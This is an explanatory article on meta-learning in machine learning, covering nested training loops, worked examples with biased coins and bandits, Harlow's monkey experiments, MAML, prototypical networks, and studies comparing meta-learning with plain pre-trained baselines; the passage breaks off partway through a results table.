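# Meta-learning: how systems learn to find useful patterns, and how optimising the search goes wrong

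## What meta-learning is and how it differs from ordinary learning

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses experience of many learning problems to improve how it learns the next one. An ordinary program learns to tell cats from dogs. A meta-learning program trains on many such sorting problems so that it can learn a new one, such as telling cats from horses, from a handful of pictures. Its main attraction is the hope of learning new tasks with less data and computing power. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that deep learning has succeeded largely where people can collect or simulate vast amounts of data and have huge computing resources, which excludes many applications where data are rare or expensive. These include medicine, where records of a particular disease may be few, and robotics,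 where every trial takes time and wears out the robot.

### Ordinary learning and its assumptions

Ordinary supervised learning starts with a single dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs and searches for a pattern that connects them. The search runs over the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, usually written θ. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct outputs, and training adjusts θ to lower the loss. An engineer then checks the result on examples not used in training.

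Data alone never determine which pattern is right. If three points on a graph lie nearly in a row, one can draw a straight line that passes close to all of them, or any number of curves that pass exactly through them, and these give different predictions for where a fourth point will fall. The choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data. This bias comes partly from the form of the model, which might allow only straight lines, and partly from the training method, the starting values, and any penalty on large parameters.

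In conventional practice, a person fixes all of this beforehand, and the learner starts from scratch on every new dataset. Hospedales and colleagues observe that the choice can drastically affect both accuracy and the amount of data needed. No choice is good for every problem, because under the "no free lunch" theorem all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. Assumptions can therefore only be judged by how well they suit the problems a learner will actually meet. Meta-learning uses data to learn which assumptions suit those problems.

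### Two nested loops

Let φ stand for the assumptions that the system may adjust, its meta-parameters, and let $A_\varphi$ stand for the learning procedure they define. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) treats such a procedure as a function: task-specific information goes in and a decision comes out. Tasks T come from a task distribution p(T), the family of problems of interest. Each task has a support set $S_T$, the examples on which the learner adapts, and a query set $Q_T$, separate examples on which the adapted learner gets its score. Meta-learning then means solving

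$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[L_T\big(A_{\varphi}(S_T),\,Q_T\big)\Big]$$

The aim is to find the φ for which a learner, after training on a task's support set, makes the smallest errors on that task's query set, averaged over tasks. This average error is the meta-objective. In practice, it is computed over a finite collection of training tasks.

Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, describe this as "nesting two search problems". Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the nesting with a collection of animal pictures that has only ten images of each animal, too few to train an ordinary network. The program draws a task, telling cats from horses, and takes a few labelled pictures of each as the support set. It sets up a learner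 according to φ and trains it on those pictures. This is the inner loop, and it produces parameters θ′ fitted to that one task. The program then tests the adapted learner on the query pictures and records the loss. After the program has done this for a batch of tasks, the outer loop adjusts φ to lower the average query loss. The program then discards every θ′ and begins again with the new φ.

The system therefore stores what separates cats from horses in θ′, which lasts only as long as the task. It stores what all the animal tasks share (finding the creature in the picture, attending to ears, noses and silhouettes) in φ, which persists across tasks. The inner loop uses the current φ but cannot change it.

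In the formula, φ can be a set of starting weights, the strength of a penalty, or the loss function that the inner loop minimises. It can also be the weights of a network that takes the whole support set as input and outputs θ′ in one pass, in which case the inner loop involves no step-by-step optimisation.

Researchers keep the query set separate from the support set because a learner could otherwise earn a perfect score by memorising the support set. For the same reason, they run meta-testing on tasks that the outer loop never saw, freezing φ and letting the system adapt to each task. A system that does well on its training tasks but badly on these has meta-overfitted, which Hospedales and colleagues call relatively common, especially when training tasks are few. Hoppmann and Scholz caution that "fast" in such tests can mean few training steps (adaptation speed) or few examples (sample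 efficiency), and that many papers leave both measures implicit in their tables and graphs, which makes results hard to compare.

### A mint of biased coins

For example, suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin in equal quantities. They look identical, but one kind lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each coin is a task. The support set is one flip and the query set is the next, for which the learner has to give a probability of heads.

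A learner that knows nothing about the mint might start with a uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads on the next flip with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the first flip lands heads, that probability is 2/3, or about 0.67.

A learner that has inferred the mint's habits from earlier coins treats the two kinds of coin as equally likely before the first flip. After one head, the probability that the coin is the heads-heavy kind is 0.9, so the learner predicts heads on the next flip with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

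The designer does not have to build the two kinds of coin into the outer loop. In this symmetrical mint with one-flip support sets, φ can be a single number, the probability the learner assigns to the second flip matching the first. Over many coins, the two flips match 82 per cent of the time. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome, the φ with the lowest average loss equals that frequency, 0.82. Its average loss per coin is 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the learner with the uniform prior and 0.69 for one that always answers one half.

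When the support set contains more flips, φ has to hold more, such as a full prior over biases. The comparison is as follows.

| Flips seen | Prediction of heads, mint known | Prediction of heads, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Two heads | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Three heads | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Four heads | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| One head, one tail | 0.50 | 0.50 |

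The uniform learner needs four heads in a row to pass the estimate that the other learner reaches after one. After several hundred flips the two would hardly differ, so a learned inductive bias is mainly useful when data are scarce.

This is a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each coin has its own bias, the biases come from a common prior, and the learner infers both the biases and the prior. Hospedales and colleagues consider such models valuable for understanding meta-learning, though the inner loops of most systems are far too complicated for exact calculations like these.

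Meta-overfitting is also easy to produce. If the outer loop sees only five coins, each flipped many times, the chance that all five are of the same kind is 1 in 16. A learner that saw five heads-heavy coins and concluded that the mint makes no others would still predict heads with probability 0.9 after seeing a new coin land tails once, when the correct probability is 0.18. A fair coin from another mint would be a different problem, because no number of coins from the first mint would prepare the learner for it.

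### From Harlow's monkeys to a definition

Psychologists studied learning to learn well before programmers did. In 1942 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson coined the term "deutero-learning" for the way a subject learns faster over a series of similar experiments. Thomas (2019) recounts in *Learning to Learn* that Bateson had no data, only two hypothetical graphs, which closely anticipated the results that the psychologist Harry Harlow published seven years later.

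Harlow gave monkeys 344 puzzles. Each used a new pair of objects, and choosing the right one earned a reward. A monkey had to guess on the first trial, but could use the result on the second. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52 per cent of the time over the first eight puzzles and more than 90 per cent over the last 112. Marvin Levine, a student of Harlow's, later summed up the habit that produces such scores as "win-stay, lose-shift", which means choosing the same object again if it was rewarded and otherwise switching. That rule works for any pair of objects, so in the notation above it belongs in φ.

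Why the monkeys improved is less certain. Harlow doubted that they still retained hundreds of specific habits, and thought they had gained a general ability to learn such problems. But Medin cites later experiments in which monkeys remembered individual pairs for months. He argues that the monkeys could have improved without any complex abstraction, simply by generalising their expectations of reward from one problem to the next.

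Practice alone does not seem to be enough. In one experiment that Medin reviews, monkeys that had 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects did about as well on new puzzles as monkeys with no training. In another, monkeys that worked through 216 problems made by recombining four objects did very well on new puzzles immediately. The number of problems seems to matter more than the number of trials, although the recombined problems also gave the monkeys a lot of practice with reversals, in which a formerly correct object becomes the wrong one.

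In computing, Hospedales and colleagues trace the literature to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) recalls that he took genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, and applied it to itself to evolve better ways of breeding programs, with further levels stacked on top. The thesis was more a proposal than a demonstration, and Schmidhuber conceded in it that the computers of the day were clearly not powerful enough for his self-referential scheme.

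In the 1990s, Thrun compared several "lifelong learning" methods on object recognition and found that those which drew on earlier tasks generalised more accurately from less data. *Learning to Learn* (Thrun and Pratt, 1998) gave the definition that later authors usually cite. A system learns to learn if its performance on tasks from a given family improves with the number of tasks it has seen. In ordinary learning, performance improves with the number of examples from one task. Harlow's monkeys and the coin learner both meet Thrun and Pratt's definition.

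### Where meta-learning stops and its neighbours begin

Hospedales and colleagues complain that the definition is so broad that it includes several techniques few people now call meta-learning, such as transfer learning and multi-task learning.

Transfer learning uses experience from a source task to help with a target task. Its claimed benefits are similar to those of meta-learning. The *Guest Editors' Introduction* (1997) to an issue of the journal *Machine Learning* mentions fewer training examples or fewer computer cycles. The two methods differ in how they produce the knowledge that is carried over. In the usual form of transfer, an engineer trains a network on the source task in the ordinary way and reuses its weights. This training never measures how well the weights prepare the network for another task, whereas the outer loop in meta-learning does. In the coin example, transfer would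 mean studying one coin at length, finding a bias of 0.9, and using that estimate for the next coin, where it would be right half the time.

Multi-task learning trains one model on several related tasks at once. Caruana found that this helped a network generalise better in real domains, because each task served as inductive bias for the others. The list of tasks is fixed and known. For example, a program that jointly estimated the biases of twenty coins would be doing multi-task learning, but its training would not test it on a twenty-first coin.

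Hyperparameter tuning is the ordinary practice closest to meta-learning. Hyperparameters are settings such as the step size of training, and tuning them on validation data already involves an inner and an outer search. Franceschi and colleagues show that the same mathematics covers both tuning and meta-learning. In their account, the two differ in data and purpose. Tuning usually splits the data from one task in two and looks for settings that produce one good model. Meta-learning draws on many small tasks and trains a model on each only to find a good φ. Choosing a smoothing constant for one coin by holding back some of its flips would be tuning.

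Researchers disagree about what counts as meta-learning. Schmidhuber argues that people confuse it with simple transfer, which even a standard network achieves when pre-training on one set of images helps it learn another faster. He also excludes systems that merely adjust hyperparameters. For him, a meta-learning system must learn better learning algorithms, and in the extreme case it could rewrite any part of its own code. Hospedales and colleagues instead require an explicit meta-objective that the system optimises end to end. They therefore include tuning hyperparameters by gradients but exclude tuning them by random search, though both methods have two loops. They also include systems that train repeatedly on different splits of a single task, which fits poorly with a definition based on the number of tasks.

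Both camps exclude plain pre-training, but for different reasons. Hospedales and colleagues exclude it because it does not score the model after adaptation. Schmidhuber's objection seems to be that the learning rule is still the one a human wrote. If so, a system that learns only its starting weights is also a doubtful case for him. Checking the training objective is easier, since anyone with the training code can do it, but it helps little with large general-purpose models that adapt from a few examples without being explicitly trained to do so. Hoppmann and Scholz think that, without precise definitions and measures, it is difficult to judge whether such abilities are genuine meta-learning. Thrun and Pratt's older definition is more practical for those models because it concerns behaviour, which an experimenter can test by plotting performance on new tasks against the number of training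 tasks.

### Four parts that can fail

Under any of these definitions, a meta-learning system has four parts, and each can fail while the others work as intended. One is the learned procedure. A coin learner whose φ is a single matching probability cannot use a second support flip, and a richer procedure may do something other than what its designers wanted. Another is the set of tasks, which can fail in the way the example with five coins of one kind showed.

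The score can also fail, because it is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one people want. Franceschi and colleagues call the validation loss in hyperparameter tuning a proxy. Psychologists had the same problem with learning sets. Thomas describes how J. M. Warren proposed in 1965 to compare the learning abilities of species by their second-trial scores. A rhesus monkey reached 85 per cent after 400 problems and a rat only 60 per cent after 1,800. Warren abandoned the idea in 1974 because the puzzles were visual and the ranking might reflect eyesight. In a later experiment with odours, three rats averaged 87 per cent on the second trial of problems 16 to 30.

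The last part is selection, which keeps whichever candidate scored best. Suppose a thousand candidate rules predict the second flip of each of the same ten coins by guessing at random. The chance that at least one predicts all ten correctly is about 62 per cent. The best possible rule for this mint, which is right 82 per cent of the time, gets all ten right only about once in seven attempts.

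## Learning a starting point or a representation

In the simplest learned procedures, the outer loop adjusts only the weights from which training starts, or the way the learner represents its inputs. The rest of the inner loop follows a fixed rule written by an engineer. (Other systems learn the update rule itself.) The standard examples, both from 2017, are model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which learns starting weights, and prototypical networks, which learn a representation. Both did well at few-shot classification, in which a learner sorts pictures into unfamiliar classes after seeing a handful of labelled examples. Later experiments cast doubt on how much the inner loop learns, and on whether the outer loop works better than ordinary pre-training.

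### MAML step by step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed MAML for any model that learns by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here φ is a complete set of network weights. For each task T, the inner loop starts from φ and takes a step of size α on the support set:

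$$\theta'_T=\varphi-\alpha\,\nabla L_T(\varphi,S_T)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The outer loop then changes the starting weights φ to lower the average query loss, which is measured with the adapted weights.

To make that correction, the program has to work out how a different start would have changed the finish. Moving φ moves θ′ directly, and it also changes the slope that the inner step followed. The chain rule combines the two effects into the meta-gradient:

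$$\nabla_{\varphi}L_T(\theta'_T,Q_T)=\big(I-\alpha H_T\big)\,\nabla L_T(\theta'_T,Q_T)$$

I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at φ, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Each inner step contributes one such bracket, so differentiating through a long adaptation takes a lot of computation.

The first-order shortcut drops αH and leaves only the identity. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) explains that the program then adapts to a task, computes the query gradient at the adapted weights, and applies that gradient to the starting weights.

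Finn and colleagues tested both versions on miniImageNet, a benchmark of small colour photographs in 100 classes, 64 of which are used for training. In the usual test, the learner gets one or five labelled pictures from each of five new classes, so guessing scores 20 per cent. Full MAML scored 48.70 per cent with one picture per class and 63.11 per cent with five. The first-order version scored 48.07 and 63.15 per cent, and ran about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that second derivatives matter little because networks of this type are almost linear over short distances.

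Finn and colleagues also tried a problem on which ordinary pre-training does badly. Each task was a sine wave with its own height and phase, which the network had to reproduce from as few as five points. Nichol and colleagues point out that if the phases cover a full cycle evenly, the waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on all of them together learns a flat line. MAML's starting point also gives roughly a flat line, but a few gradient steps turn it into the right wave. When all the points came from one half of the range, Finn and colleagues' MAML network still filled in the other half. A network they pre-trained on all the tasks together could not adapt properly to so few points.

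### Two tasks worked by hand

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how the two kinds of training differ. Suppose each task has the loss a(θ − c)²/2, where c is the best value of θ for that task and a is the curvature. Task A has a = 1 and c = 0, and task B has a = 9 and c = 1. The inner loop takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1.

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses without any adaptation. The sum is lowest where θ + 9(θ − 1) = 0, which gives θ = 0.9. This is close to task B's optimum of θ = 1 because an error of the same size adds nine times as much loss on task B as on task A.

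An inner step multiplies the distance from c by 1 − 0.1a. In task A this factor is 0.9, so the learner covers only a tenth of the distance. In task B it is 0.1, so the learner covers nine tenths. The loss after the step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(1-0.1a)^2\,(\theta-c)^2$$

The step effectively changes the weights on the two tasks from 1 and 9 to 0.81 and 0.09. Apart from the factor of one half, MAML minimises 0.81θ² + 0.09(θ − 1)², which is smallest at θ = 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. This starting point is close to the solution of the task on which the learner moves slowly, because one step covers most of the distance to the other task's solution.

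The first-order version leaves out the bracket in the meta-gradient, so it uses the factor 1 − 0.1a only once. Both tasks then have a weight of 0.9, and the starting point is 0.5.

| Method | Starting point | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.3285 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.1125 |
| MAML | 0.1 | 3.65 | 0.0405 |

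MAML's loss is about eight times that of joint training before adaptation and about an eighth of it afterwards. The shortcut gets part of the benefit, and running the outer loop for longer would not move it from 0.5 to 0.1. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this bias in first-order MAML as irreducible. The nearly equal scores on miniImageNet may therefore not hold for other benchmarks or networks.

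The difference disappears if the curvatures are equal. With a = 4 for both tasks, for example, joint training weights them equally and starts at 0.5. The inner step multiplies both weights by 0.36, so MAML also starts at 0.5. The advantage also fades with more adaptation. After fifty inner steps, a learner from either start would be within 0.005 of the solution to whichever task it faced.

*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) proves a more general result for linear regression with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, where hard means that gradient descent converges slowly. MAML gains substantially over training without adaptation only if the tasks differ in hardness, the solutions to the hard tasks lie close together, and the centre of those solutions is far from that of the easy tasks. In the example, task A is the hard one, despite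 its gentler curve.

The example leaves out sampling noise, because the support and query losses are identical. Nichol and colleagues account for noise by expanding the meta-gradient for small inner steps. One term pulls φ towards the joint-training solution. Another makes gradients computed on different batches from the same task point in more similar directions, so a step on one batch also helps with the other. For one inner step, the weight of the second term relative to the first is 2α in MAML and α in the first-order version. The first-order version may work partly because it keeps this second term.

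They also introduced Reptile, an even simpler method that trains on a task for several steps and then moves φ part of the way towards the result. It needs no query set. In the two-task example, Reptile with a single inner step is the same as joint training, and φ ends at 0.9. With very many steps, φ ends at 0.5, halfway between the two solutions.

### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with an average. Here φ is the set of weights of an embedding network, which turns each picture into a point in a space of many dimensions. Training aims to place pictures of the same class close together. For a new task, the system embeds the support pictures and averages the points in each class k to get a prototype:

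$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x\in S_k}f_{\varphi}(x)$$

It then embeds a query picture and turns the squared distances d from each prototype into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-d(f_{\varphi}(x),c_k)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-d(f_{\varphi}(x),c_j)\big)}$$

Suppose two pictures of cats land at (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two of horses at (2, 2) and (2, 4). The prototypes are (1, 1) for cats and (2, 3) for horses. A new picture that lands at (1, 2) has a squared distance of 1 from the cat prototype and 2 from the horse prototype, so the system gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. If the picture does show a cat, the outer loop adjusts the embedding to raise that probability.

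With squared distances, the classifier is linear in the embedded picture. Expanding the square gives each class a score of 2c·f(x) − c·c, plus a term that is the same for every class and cancels out. The support set therefore determines the classifier's weights through a formula, and all the complicated processing happens in the embedding. Snell and colleagues argue that this simple inductive bias suits tasks with very little data, where a more flexible classifier would overfit.

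Prototypical networks scored 49.42 per cent on miniImageNet with one example per class and 68.20 per cent with five. The first score is within the margin of error of MAML's, and the second is clearly higher. The number of classes in the training tasks contributed to these results. Snell and colleagues trained on tasks with 20 or 30 classes and tested on tasks with five, on the theory that harder tasks force the network to draw finer distinctions. When Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the method for *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* and trained it on five-class tasks, it scored only 44.42 and 64.24 per cent.

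The method also applies to fewer kinds of problems than MAML. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that the method is hard to use outside supervised learning, whereas Finn and colleagues used MAML to teach simulated robots to run at new speeds and in new directions.

### What changes in the inner loop

MAML allows every weight in the network to change for each new task. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) examined whether these changes matter. It separated the network's body, the earlier layers that extract features from a picture, from its head, the final layer that turns those features into class labels. The head has to change, since its first output may mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The body could learn new features for each task or reuse the ones it has.

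Raghu and colleagues trained a network with ordinary MAML, then froze layers of the body during adaptation to new tasks. With all four layers frozen, accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent with one example per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent with five. They also compared the network's features before and after adaptation on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The body scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5, and the same pattern appeared a third of the way through training. They conclude that MAML works mainly by reusing features. However, the two-point drop with five examples is larger than the variation they report between training runs, so adapting the body may have helped slightly when there was more data.

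They next removed inner-loop updates to the body during training as well. This version, called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), scored 46.7 and 61.5 per cent. It trained 1.7 times as fast as MAML and earned about twice the reward on a simulated running task. Finally, they removed the head at test time and labelled each query picture by its similarity to the support pictures, much as a prototypical network does. This version, called NIL ("no inner loop"), scored 48.0 and 62.2 per cent.

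NIL still needs the support set to label pictures, so it doesn't have the fault of a learner that ignores the set altogether. But it adapts only by comparing pictures in a space that the outer loop has already fixed. Finn and colleagues partly expected this in 2017, when they wrote that, given a broadly suitable representation, slight changes mainly to the top layer could produce good results.

Raghu and colleagues' results suggest a larger role for the outer loop. They trained the body in several ways and tested each version with the NIL procedure on one example per class. MAML's features scored 48.4 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for features from an ordinary classifier trained on all the training classes and 32.9 per cent for those from a network with random weights. Training on all the tasks at once with a shared head did even worse, at 26.5 per cent, presumably because the same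 output stood for different classes in different tasks. On these figures, meta-training produces much better features than ordinary training, even if the features hardly change afterwards.

### Plain baselines catch up

That advantage depends on how well the ordinary classifier has been trained. Chen and colleagues compared four meta-learning methods with a baseline that trains a normal classifier on all the training classes, freezes its features, and fits a new final layer to the support set. They found that earlier work had badly underestimated this baseline, partly by training it without data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the pictures). With augmentation, its accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 36.35 to 42.11 per cent with one example per class and from 54.50 to 62.53 per cent with five. MAML scored 46.47 and 62.71 per cent in the same tests. A variant of the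 baseline that compares the angles between features and class weights reached 48.24 and 66.43 per cent.

They then repeated the comparison with a deeper network, an 18-layer ResNet, and added a data set of 200 bird species. The last column of the table gives the results for systems that trained on miniImageNet and were then tested on the birds.

| Accuracy in per cent | miniImageNet, five examples | Birds, one example | Birds, five examples | miniImageNet to birds, five examples |
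|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.27 | 65.51 | 82.85 | 65.57 |
| Baseline with angles | 75.68 | 67.02 | 83.58 | 62.04 |
| Prototypical networks | 73.68 | 72.99 | 86.64 | 62.02 |
| MAML (first-order) | 65.72 | 68.42 | 83.47 | 51.34 |

The plain baseline did best when the new classes came from a different data set, and MAML was 14 points behind. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of adaptation. The meta-learners had been trained only on tasks from one data set, and MAML took just a few gradient steps on each new task. Its accuracy improved significantly with 100 steps, so the 14-point gap is partly due to the test conditions.

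But the same table contains evidence for meta-training. With one example of each bird, prototypical networks beat the plain baseline by more than seven points. In another test, the systems trained on handwritten characters from non-Latin alphabets and then saw one example each of new digits and Latin letters. MAML beat the baseline by eight points in that test, but by only about two when the systems saw five examples. Chen and colleagues used no augmentation in the character tests and suspect that the baseline overfitted.

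Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, made a stronger case for the baseline. They merged all the training tasks into one classification problem, trained a network on it in the ordinary way, then discarded its final layer and froze the rest. For each new task, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the frozen network's embeddings of the support pictures. With a 12-layer ResNet, this scored 62.02 per cent on miniImageNet with one example and 79.64 per cent with five, about level with MetaOptNet, the best meta-learning method in their comparison. Training a second network to imitate the first one's outputs added two or three points.

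With a small four-layer network of the kind used in 2017, the baseline scored 55.25 and 71.56 per cent, against the 49.42 and 68.20 per cent that Snell and colleagues had reported, so network size does not explain the result. On Meta-Dataset, a benchmark made from ten image collections, the baseline averaged 68.02 per cent. The best earlier results on each collection, which Tian and colleagues took from seven methods and three network designs, averaged 60.94 per cent. The baseline did better on every collection except pictures of aircraft.

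Raghu and colleagues got only 39.7 per cent from ordinary classification, but they used a narrower network and labelled pictures by similarity alone. With a larger network, Tian and colleagues found that switching from nearest-neighbour labelling to logistic regression on rescaled features added about five points with one example and nine with five. Augmentation added almost six points to the one-example score of Chen and colleagues' baseline. Choices like these could account for much of the gap between Raghu and colleagues' score and these higher ones. If so, the nine-point advantage of meta-training in their test is a poor guide to what a well-trained classifier can do.

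*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in few-shot classification the training method and the adaptation method can be completely disentangled. If so, an engineer can choose each one separately, and tailoring the starting point to a particular inner loop brings little benefit on these tasks. This goes against the reasoning behind MAML, which is that the starting point and the inner step should be trained together because the best starting point depends on the inner step, as it does in the two-task example.

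The baseline is plain pre-training, so it falls outside Hospedales and colleagues' definition of meta-learning. But it roughly fits Thrun and Pratt's definition, because its performance on new tasks improved as it saw more classes. When Tian and colleagues added 16 classes to the 64 used for training, accuracy on new miniImageNet classes with one example of each rose from 62.02 to 63.59 per cent, although the extra classes also brought extra pictures.

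### Where meta-training may still help

Tian and colleagues say their results do not refute meta-learning in general. Few-shot classification is unusual because the classes in different tasks do not conflict, so an engineer can merge the tasks into one large problem. When the team instead gave each task its own head, accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 62.02 to 58.53 per cent. Some families of tasks cannot be merged because they conflict. The same input has a different correct output in each of the sine-wave tasks, and a simulated robot cannot run forwards and backwards at once. Tian and colleagues suggest that methods like MAML may still be preferable in reinforcement learning.

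Feature reuse may also reflect a limitation of the benchmarks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points to BOIL, which, unlike ANIL, adapts the body in the inner loop and leaves the head alone. BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different data set, which suggests that relying on old features works poorly when the new tasks need different ones. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) supports this on a practical problem, identifying crops from time series. In tests with 20 examples per class, adapting the body and head together was always more accurate than adapting the head alone. When only the head could adapt, ANIL did no better than the other meta-learning methods, even though it had been trained that way.

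Scale also seems to matter. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares meta-learning with ordinary deep learning across network sizes and amounts of training data. Meta-learning was usually at least as accurate, except when both the network and the training set were large. With small networks, it also tended to reach its best performance in fewer rounds of fine-tuning, but results with large networks were mixed. These results fit the idea that meta-training makes up for a shortage of data or capacity, though they come from one family of tasks.

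The trend counts against meta-training if it extends to large pre-trained models, which learn general features from far more data than any few-shot benchmark contains. Tian and colleagues found an early hint of this in 2020. With five examples per class, a network trained on miniImageNet without labels scored 73.04 per cent and the same network trained with labels scored 73.81 per cent, so the labelled tasks had added almost nothing to the features.

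However, a large pre-trained model is hard to interpret as a baseline. It differs from a meta-learned network in the amount of training data as well as the method, and its pre-training data may have included the supposedly new classes. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) critically examines assumptions about pre-training.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches. *TabTune* (2025), a software library for models pre-trained on tables, offers fine-tuning on support and query sets. It recommends this method mainly for data sets with fewer than 10,000 rows and warns that the method takes more passes through the data. The library draws both sets from the user's own table, so the model trains on many small versions of a single problem.

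## Learning that happens without changing the weights

MAML adapts to a new task by changing the network's weights with a rule that an engineer wrote. A network with a memory can adapt without such a rule, and its weights stay fixed after meta-training. It stores what it learns about the new task in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes its input. The weights are then the meta-parameters φ, and the inner loop is just running the network.

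### Learning in a recurrent network's memory

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries along a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe it with two functions that share the same weights:

$$s_t=g_{\varphi}(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=f_{\varphi}(x_t,s_{t-1})$$

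One function updates the hidden state s after each input x, and a second produces the output y. If the weights are fixed and the state returns to the same starting value before each task, the two functions together are a learning algorithm, because they turn a stream of experience into a stream of predictions or actions.

Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained networks in this way in 2001. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) explains the method with regression tasks, each using a different function from the same family. At each step the network receives an x and has to output the matching y. It also receives the correct y for the previous step, which lets it infer the function. Ordinary backpropagation adjusts the weights over many tasks. After enough tasks, the network improves within each new one even with its weights fixed.

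A network trained on the mint's coins would need to keep only one number in its hidden state, the number of heads minus the number of tails, because that difference is enough to determine the odds between the two kinds of coin. The weights hold what is true of every coin from the mint.

### Exploring first and exploiting later

In Hochreiter's tasks, the network receives the correct answer whatever it does, but a reinforcement learning agent sees only the reward for the action it took. The agent therefore also has to decide which actions to try for the information they provide. Wang and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, as did Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) in *RL²*. The network receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase total reward. The name RL² refers to using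 a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network to carry out a fast one.

In Duan and colleagues' set-up, a task can include several episodes, such as several runs through the same maze. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. The outer loop maximises the total reward across a task's episodes, so a slow first run is worthwhile if it makes later runs faster.

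The simplest tasks of this kind are bandits, named after slot machines. Suppose an agent has ten pulls to divide between two machines. Machine A pays one coin with probability 0.6 in every task. Machine B pays one coin with probability 0.9 in half of the tasks and 0.1 in the other half. If the agent had only one pull, A would be the better choice, because B pays 0.5 coins on average. An agent that plays A for all ten pulls earns 6 coins on average.

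Now suppose the agent tries B once, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise switches to A for the rest. The first pull earns 0.5 on average. If B pays, the chance that B is the good kind rises to 0.9, and each later pull of B is worth 0.82, as with the coins. If B doesn't pay, each later pull of A is worth 0.6. The two cases are equally likely, so the nine later pulls average 0.71 each and the expected total is 6.89.

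The best strategy is a little more patient than that. One episode might go as follows.

| Pull | Result of the previous pull | Chance that B is the good kind | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5 | B |
| 2 | B paid | 0.9 | B |
| 3 | B did not pay | 0.5 | B |
| 4 | B did not pay | 0.1 | A |
| 5 to 10 | Whatever A paid | 0.1 | A |

At the third pull the agent has no more information about B than it had at the start, but with eight pulls left, trying B again is still worthwhile. On the tenth pull, with the same information, it should choose A. The network therefore needs to keep track of the pull number as well as B's record, and Wang and colleagues gave theirs the number of the current pull. The network doesn't receive the probabilities in the table. Training favours the weights that earn the most over whole episodes, and those weights have to produce choices like these.

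Wang and colleagues tested a harder version with eleven arms and five pulls. One arm, different in each task, paid 5, and nine others paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the amount it paid showed which arm was worth 5. The trained network pulled this arm first, then the one worth 5 every time after that. That strategy earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other ten arms one by one earns 11. Two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, could not use the connection between the arms.

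They also turned Harlow's monkey experiment into a computer game with pairs of photographs. A network that solved it chose arbitrarily on the first trial and correctly from the second trial on, even with photographs it had never seen. But training was unreliable. With the best settings, 43 per cent of runs reached top performance, compared with 26 per cent for a simpler network.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms on bandits whose arms had random payout rates. One of these algorithms, the Gittins index, gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. The table shows the average total reward.

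| Task | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
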